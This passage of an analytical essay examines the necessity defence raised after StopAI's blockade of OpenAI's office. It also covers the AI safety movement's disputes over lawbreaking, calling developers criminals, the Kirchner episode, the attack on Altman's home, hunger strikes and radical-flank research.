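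The defence's best answer is that courts should consider how soon the last chance to prevent the harm will pass, rather than how soon the harm will occur. If nobody can switch off a superintelligence once it exists, that chance will pass before the harm is visible, perhaps long before. Reichstadter compared the situation to being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". The Model Penal Code's version of necessity does not require an imminent threat, which suggests that the idea is respectable, but California has not adopted that version. A further, practical objection is that if any day might be the last chance, then every day for years is an emergency, and the imminence requirement no longer excludes anyone.

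The necessity defence requires that the defendant had no adequate alternative, which was a problem for Kaufmyn. The police had offered to let the protesters continue lawfully on the pavement, a few feet from where they sat. The protesters could also lobby, sue, petition or campaign for a ballot measure. In a 1985 case, *In re Weller*, people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant hadn't shown that they lacked an adequate alternative, so a California appeal court rejected their necessity defence. They too feared mass death, so the requirement applies even when the feared harm is that large.

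StopAI could reply that an alternative has to be *adequate*, and that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only five months before the blockade. A 1974 case gives this reply some support. A prisoner had escaped because other inmates were threatening her with rape, and the court accepted that a history of futile complaints could make further complaints pointless. But she faced an attack within hours or days, and escaping directly prevented it. A campaign that has failed so far may still succeed, and Kaufmyn's turn towards City Hall after the trial suggests she had not given up on legislators.

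Hsiung had contacted the authorities dozens of times, but the appeal judges still doubted that he had run out of options, because he had not filed the sworn complaint that California's animal cruelty law provides for. StopAI had no equivalent complaint to file, since no law forbids building AGI. That left the activists with fewer remedies, which helps a necessity defence, but it also meant they were asking a court to treat lawful work as the evil that justified a crime.

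The chain is the weakest part of the defence. OpenAI trains its models in data centres, and its staff can work without going through that door. Nobody was due at the office that day, and OpenAI's competitors were unaffected. Even someone certain that AGI would kill everyone could not reasonably have thought that chaining the door of the Third Street office would stop it.

A defender might reply that the blockade's expected benefit far outweighed the harm of sitting in front of a closed office. If the publicity lowered the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, then with eight billion people alive it would save 80 lives in expectation. This moral argument deserves an answer, though the one-in-a-hundred-million figure is invented and nobody knows whether the real effect was positive. As a legal defence, the same calculation would excuse burning the building down if arson lowered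 the risk slightly more, so courts have good reason to insist on an emergency and a direct remedy.

### Schoon and indirect civil disobedience

Federal courts on the West Coast apply a broader rule. In December 1989, about 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They splashed fake blood and disrupted the office's work. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that necessity can never excuse what it called indirect civil disobedience. This means breaking a law, or interfering with a government policy, that is not itself the target of the protest. A Black customer who sat at a whites-only lunch counter was breaking the rule he objected to, but the Tucson protesters did not object to the rules against obstructing a tax office.

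The judges gave three reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted cannot count as a legal harm merely because someone opposes it. A protest of this kind is unlikely to end the harm by itself, because the protesters have to persuade someone else to act. And protesters always have a lawful alternative, which is to petition Congress.

On its face, the rule applies to StopAI, whose members did not object to the law of trespass. Reichstadter practically conceded the second point when he said the blockades mattered because they had "gotten attention around the world". The defence could still try to distinguish the case. OpenAI is a private company, and Congress has never decided that it should build AGI. Blocking its doors also interferes with the activity that StopAI wants to end, whereas the Tucson tax office was not itself involved in the fighting in El Salvador. That distinction would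 be more convincing if the blockade had interrupted any work on AGI.

*Schoon* did not bind Begert. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a defence to federal crimes, while Kaufmyn faced charges under California's penal code, and California's appellate courts decide what counts as a defence to those charges. A state judge may find *Schoon* persuasive but has to follow decisions such as *Hsiung*. California judges consider the defence's requirements one by one instead of ruling it out for a whole class of protest, but a planned political blockade is still likely to fail several of them.

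### An honest mistake about the law

The court rejected Hsiung's necessity argument but overturned two of his three convictions. One of the two was for trespass with intent to interfere with a lawful business, under the same subsection as one of Kaufmyn's charges. That crime requires specific intent, and the court held that a defendant who honestly but mistakenly believed necessity made his conduct lawful might lack that intent. The jury should therefore have heard why Hsiung believed his conduct was lawful, even though he was wrong.

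This may be how Russell's testimony became relevant at Kaufmyn's trial. It is also probably her best legal argument, since she would need to show only that she sincerely thought she was acting lawfully, not that extinction was imminent. Reichstadter's speech at the door about a "right of necessity" would help show that the belief wasn't an afterthought.

But Hsiung had written opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor, and nothing comparable has emerged for Kaufmyn. StopAI also described the blockade as civil disobedience, which makes it harder for her to claim that she thought it was lawful. The lawyer Simpson pointed out in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that such a belief is no defence to trespass by refusing to leave, because that crime needs no specific intent. Kaufmyn's conviction for refusing to disperse would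 probably stand for the same reason.

*Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reports that a deputy to California's attorney general objected to the ruling, complaining to the state's Supreme Court that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". That overstates the ruling, which covers only crimes of specific intent and requires a belief about the law, not just morality. Sincere activists could still use it, though. Hsiung's lawyers also asked for review, hoping to win on necessity itself. The California Supreme Court's *Conference Results* (2026) for 29 July appear to list the case among the denied petitions, which would leave the appeal court's decision in force.

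### What the jury decided about AI

StopAI had said the trial would be the first time "a jury of normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction. If Begert withheld the necessity defence, Kaufmyn's jurors never had to answer that question. If he allowed it, they could have accepted everything Russell said about AI and still convicted her because of the pavement or because the chain was useless, since juries do not give reasons. They convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours. Their verdict does not clear OpenAI of endangering anyone, and neither a conviction nor an acquittal would have set a precedent for the next protester.

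A federal judge in nearby Oakland kept the subject out of another trial that spring. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued Altman and the company, alleging that they betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. At a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop Russell, Musk's expert witness, from telling jurors that AGI might be an existential risk. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI said Russell put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, or roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. OpenAI's lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their own families.

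The first objection is awkward for OpenAI because its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, although that statement gave no number. The second is stronger, since a frightened juror might punish OpenAI for something the case was not about.

On 30 April Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe but let him describe risks that she had found credible. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Her ruling is defensible because the danger of AGI had little bearing on whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. Russell's opinion was arguably much more relevant in Kaufmyn's case, where that danger was the reason for the alleged crime.

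PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that the jurors found Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission either.

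## The dispute within the AI safety movement over tactics and language

Many people who share StopAI's fear of extinction think that its blockades and its practice of calling AI developers criminals hurt the cause. Whether activists should break the law is a separate question from how harshly they should speak of developers, and some campaigners who refuse to trespass still want those developers put on trial.

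### PauseAI's break with StopAI

PauseAI campaigns for an international pause on frontier AI through lawful protest and lobbying. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group has organised in more than 15 countries on a total of $600,000, and its largest protest drew 300 people in London. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on animal welfare.

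StopAI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were previously part of PauseAI. They wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). PauseAI US says it has never worked with StopAI, though it held a protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, before he co-founded StopAI.

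Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to obey the law, follow police instructions and avoid derogatory remarks. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* gives a practical reason for avoiding violence, which it calls "the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI's *Values* adds that members must be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people already dismiss their concerns as crazy. PauseAI US goes further. Its organisers turn away signs that show blood, and one volunteer's job is to keep the pavement clear. Under those rules, Wynd Kaufmyn would have moved the few feet the police asked her to, and there would have been no trial.

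There would also have been much less publicity, which is StopAI's main answer. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five leaders, also told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

### Should developers stand trial?

Elmore keeps to the law, but she has gone further than StopAI's written proposal by predicting prosecutions. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagined an AI disaster that kills many people but leaves humanity alive to respond. She wrote that the public would turn on those responsible, perhaps in "the Berkeley trials". The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who failed to help build it. Elmore wanted AI researchers to fear being punished for building AI instead: "you're going to be tried and you're probably going to jail."

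She expects them to argue that no law forbade their work, and replies that defendants at Nuremberg said the same. An American court could not dismiss that defense so easily, because the Constitution bans retroactive punishment. She also mocks Anthropic's argument that careless rivals would otherwise take its place, summing it up as "the counterfactual made me do it".

Around September 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's leadership. In a statement on the forum LessWrong, titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it said that attacking people's character conflicts with a commitment to nonviolence. "We do not make humans the problem," it wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties", though he did not endorse all of its reasons. Several others found it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind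 of violence. PauseAI's rule against attacking character would still allow a member to accuse an executive of recklessly endangering the public, because that charge concerns what the executive did.

Commenters below the statement soon began arguing about trials. One critic pointed out that safety researchers inside the labs could write papers for PauseAI to show to politicians, but would be unlikely to help a movement that planned to prosecute them. Another cited Sun Tzu's idea of "death ground", where an army fights hardest because it cannot retreat. This commenter proposed leaving almost all AI development before 4 September 2026 unpunished and enforcing any laws that came later.

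A defender of prosecution answered that a fair trial *is* a graceful exit, because societies use courts instead of revenge. The defender wanted charges under existing statutes, opposed retroactive laws and promised to accept an acquittal. That position is respectable, and it is not a call for violence. But the defender was far too confident that reckless endangerment already covered AI development, since California has no general offence of that kind. "Nuremberg" was also a poor name for a request for due process. As another commenter noted, that tribunal sentenced the propagandist Julius Streicher to death for something that was not a crime when he did it.

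A commenter on Elmore's essay makes a better version of her threat. If the companies stop soon, the commenter expects the public to hail their leaders as heroes and would mostly let the matter rest. If they race on into a catastrophe that humanity survives, the commenter will demand an international tribunal. This gives executives a reason to stop, but if they expect prison whatever happens, they have a reason to make sure the movement loses.

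Other defenders think there is little goodwill left to protect. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people had kept quiet about OpenAI to stay on good terms with it and had got nothing in return, so they should "ratchet up pressure from the outside". The post also predicted that OpenAI, then heading for a $5 billion annual loss, would fail if its critics worked together. The critics never really worked together, and OpenAI did not fail.

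Polite language does not win everyone's support. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has written that people like the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. If PauseAI is already too radical for them, StopAI's language probably loses less support from that group than the moderates fear.

### Certainty and credibility

A second complaint is that calling developers criminals assumes too much about the danger and about what they believe. One commenter in the disendorsement thread objected that doing something harmful does not make a person bad unless the person knows it is harmful. The commenter then partly withdrew the objection, because deceiving oneself about a risk to everyone is also a moral failing. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and often agrees with Elmore's judgements, called one such judgement straightforward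 "assuming one agrees with the world-model premises". Those premises include near-certain death if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent can still condemn the developers, but must first argue about benefits and alternatives.

StopAI's conduct has made it easy to say that the group discredits the cause. At a conference for effective altruists in February 2025, a StopAI protester jumped on stage and called Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that oversees Anthropic, a "fucking murderer", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The protester also insulted the audience. Two months later, a protester shouted at an event with Bengio, who has spent years warning about AI.

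One reply is that restraint can also damage credibility. If someone says that a company is about to kill your family and then proposes a polite debate, you may conclude that he doesn't believe it. One LessWrong commenter reported seeing listeners draw that conclusion. Another thought the movement should be more combative, but through boycotts and lawsuits, which show seriousness without insulting anyone.

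Holdo, the political scientist who wrote about Kaufmyn's jailing, defends disruption on democratic grounds. He draws on Jürgen Habermas's view that civil disobedience helps keep a democracy alive, and on Clarissa Hayward's argument that disruption forces people to confront things they would prefer not to know. He reports that many people feel Kaufmyn did what all citizens should be doing. Hayward's argument suits AI well, since most people have heard the warnings and carried on as before. But Holdo moves quickly from the claim that democracies need protest, which PauseAI would accept, to a duty to disrupt. He also doesn't ask whether a blockade changes anyone's mind.

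### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

The fear that such language could lead to violence became much more concrete in November 2025. On 16 November Kirchner quarrelled with other StopAI members over the wording of a message for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, says that Kirchner demanded access to its funds that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall also recalled Kirchner saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". StopAI says that Kirchner accepted responsibility, but Kirchner has not publicly given his version of events, and no court has tested Hall's account.

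StopAI expelled Kirchner and told the police it was worried. Early on Friday 21 November, he posted that he was no longer part of the group. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, and warned both the major AI companies and, again, the police. Just before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, and later to take off their badges before leaving. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces Wired's report from that day and the statements of both activist groups.

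It is much less certain what, if anything, Kirchner threatened to do. Goldman reported that callers told police he meant to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". An officer on a police radio recording said he might have bought weapons. StopAI said, more cautiously, that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon, and that the group was "unaware of any specific threat". OpenAI's security team told staff that it saw no sign of an active threat. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and nothing public suggests that anyone has found him since.

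Within days of a member turning violent, StopAI did what it had promised to do in such a case. But its statement ended badly, with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which a forum commenter called inappropriate on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees were frightened.

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* blamed the movement's language. It quoted Kirchner's statement, in a press release for an event on the morning he vanished, that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved. Someone who believes that literally may well think a sit-in is not enough. But many others in the movement believe something similar and have never hit anyone, so one man's crisis is weak evidence of how such language affects people in general.

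### After the attack on Altman's home

The question came up again on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. The accused, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and StopAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, including one that said it was "time to actually act". On StopAI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

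Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame the groups' mere existence. He pointed to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Both may be right, because frightening language could push a few people towards violence while lawful groups give many more people an alternative to it.

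Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that someone can want states to use force against AI projects and still oppose the man with the Molotov cocktail. In his view, good laws make force predictable and avoidable because people know the rule, know who enforces it and can stay safe by obeying. An attacker acting on his own gives his victims no such choice. Under the treaty Yudkowsky wants, Altman would have nothing to fear as long as he did not build superintelligence.

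Yudkowsky's other argument is that private violence would not work. A company would replace a murdered executive, researchers would move to its competitors, and Nvidia would sell the same chips to somebody else. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, he wrote, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He argues that only a global ban could help, and that terrorism makes governments less likely to agree to one. *You can't trust violence*, written in response to the same attack, adds that violence would invite crackdowns on dissent and push AI into the hands of security agencies, out of public view.

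Some of Yudkowsky's readers were not satisfied. One said that states can be as capricious as any vigilante and cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I. Another thought an attacker might hope to scare other executives into quitting, which the point about replacements does not fully answer. Someone who expects different results can always reject an argument from results. Yudkowsky deliberately argued from results because he thought opponents would not be convinced by hearing that his allies have morals. A flat rule against hurting people is surely safer for the allies themselves.

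He also insisted that fear of a "stochastic madman" should not silence people who think humanity is in danger. This is a persuasive defence of saying that AI might kill everyone, because the public cannot weigh a danger that nobody is allowed to describe. It is a less persuasive defence of calling Altman a murderer, which adds nothing to the warning and names a person whom an unstable listener could find and attack.

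### Hunger strikes and occupations

Hunger strikers put pressure on a company without trespassing or threatening anyone. In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and refused food for about a month, demanding that the company stop racing towards AGI. He had left StopAI in August after internal disputes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), although StopAI says it removed him. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did the same. Trazzi ended his strike for medical reasons after about a week, and Sheremet ended his after a little over two weeks.

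Anthropic made no public reply. Google DeepMind told journalists that safety was a priority but made no promise. Trazzi and Sheremet's demand was the cleverer one, because a conditional promise would have required nothing of DeepMind unless the others joined in.

Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) lists further demands, including that Anthropic spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender would stop if Anthropic met any one of his eight conditions, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The easiest to meet seems to be a warning that AI "might kill everyone", which is similar to a statement Anthropic's chief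 executive signed in 2023.

Callender told Ferreira (2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be bad press for Anthropic if his hunger strike had to last 40 days or more, and that OpenAI could be next. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. A strike of 40 days can kill, and supporters who cheer him on share responsibility for what happens to him, so it also puts some moral pressure on his own side.

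Lawbreaking has spread beyond StopAI. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry after two hours. The climate group Sunrise Movement and a campaign called QuitGPT had organised the protest, and the students talked about jobs, drinking water and money in politics rather than extinction. PauseAI can disown StopAI, but it has no control over climate activists. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters in November, on the day the company went public.

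### Does a radical flank help or hurt?

Defenders of confrontation often appeal to the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. The sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with a total of 2,772 participants. Everyone read about the same moderate group, while the researchers varied the tactics and aims of a second group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect. If the result carried over to AI, StopAI's blockades would increase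 support for PauseAI, but StopAI's demand to destroy every advanced model would not.

For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after a campaign by the British group Just Stop Oil. In November 2022 its members climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, so it cannot prove that the protests caused the rise.

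So "counterproductive" is too sweeping if it means that radicals always damage moderates, but the radicals themselves do lose support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of these findings apply to AI. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of European protests against genetically modified crops, noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work. British people had known about climate change and Friends of the Earth for decades before the gantry protests. Many Americans may first hear that AI could cause human extinction from a story about StopAI, and they would not know of a moderate group that could benefit from the contrast. The similar names of PauseAI and StopAI add to the problem. After the attack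 on Altman's home, Goldman had to explain to readers that the two were different organisations, whereas researchers in the experiments told participants how the moderate and radical groups differed.

The experiments also compared tactics and aims, so they provide very little evidence about the effects of calling named people criminals. They measured the opinions of the general public, whereas the moderates worry mainly about the reactions of a few hundred lab researchers, officials and funders. A blockade that makes PauseAI look sensible to a voter could still make a safety researcher at OpenAI stop answering PauseAI's emails.
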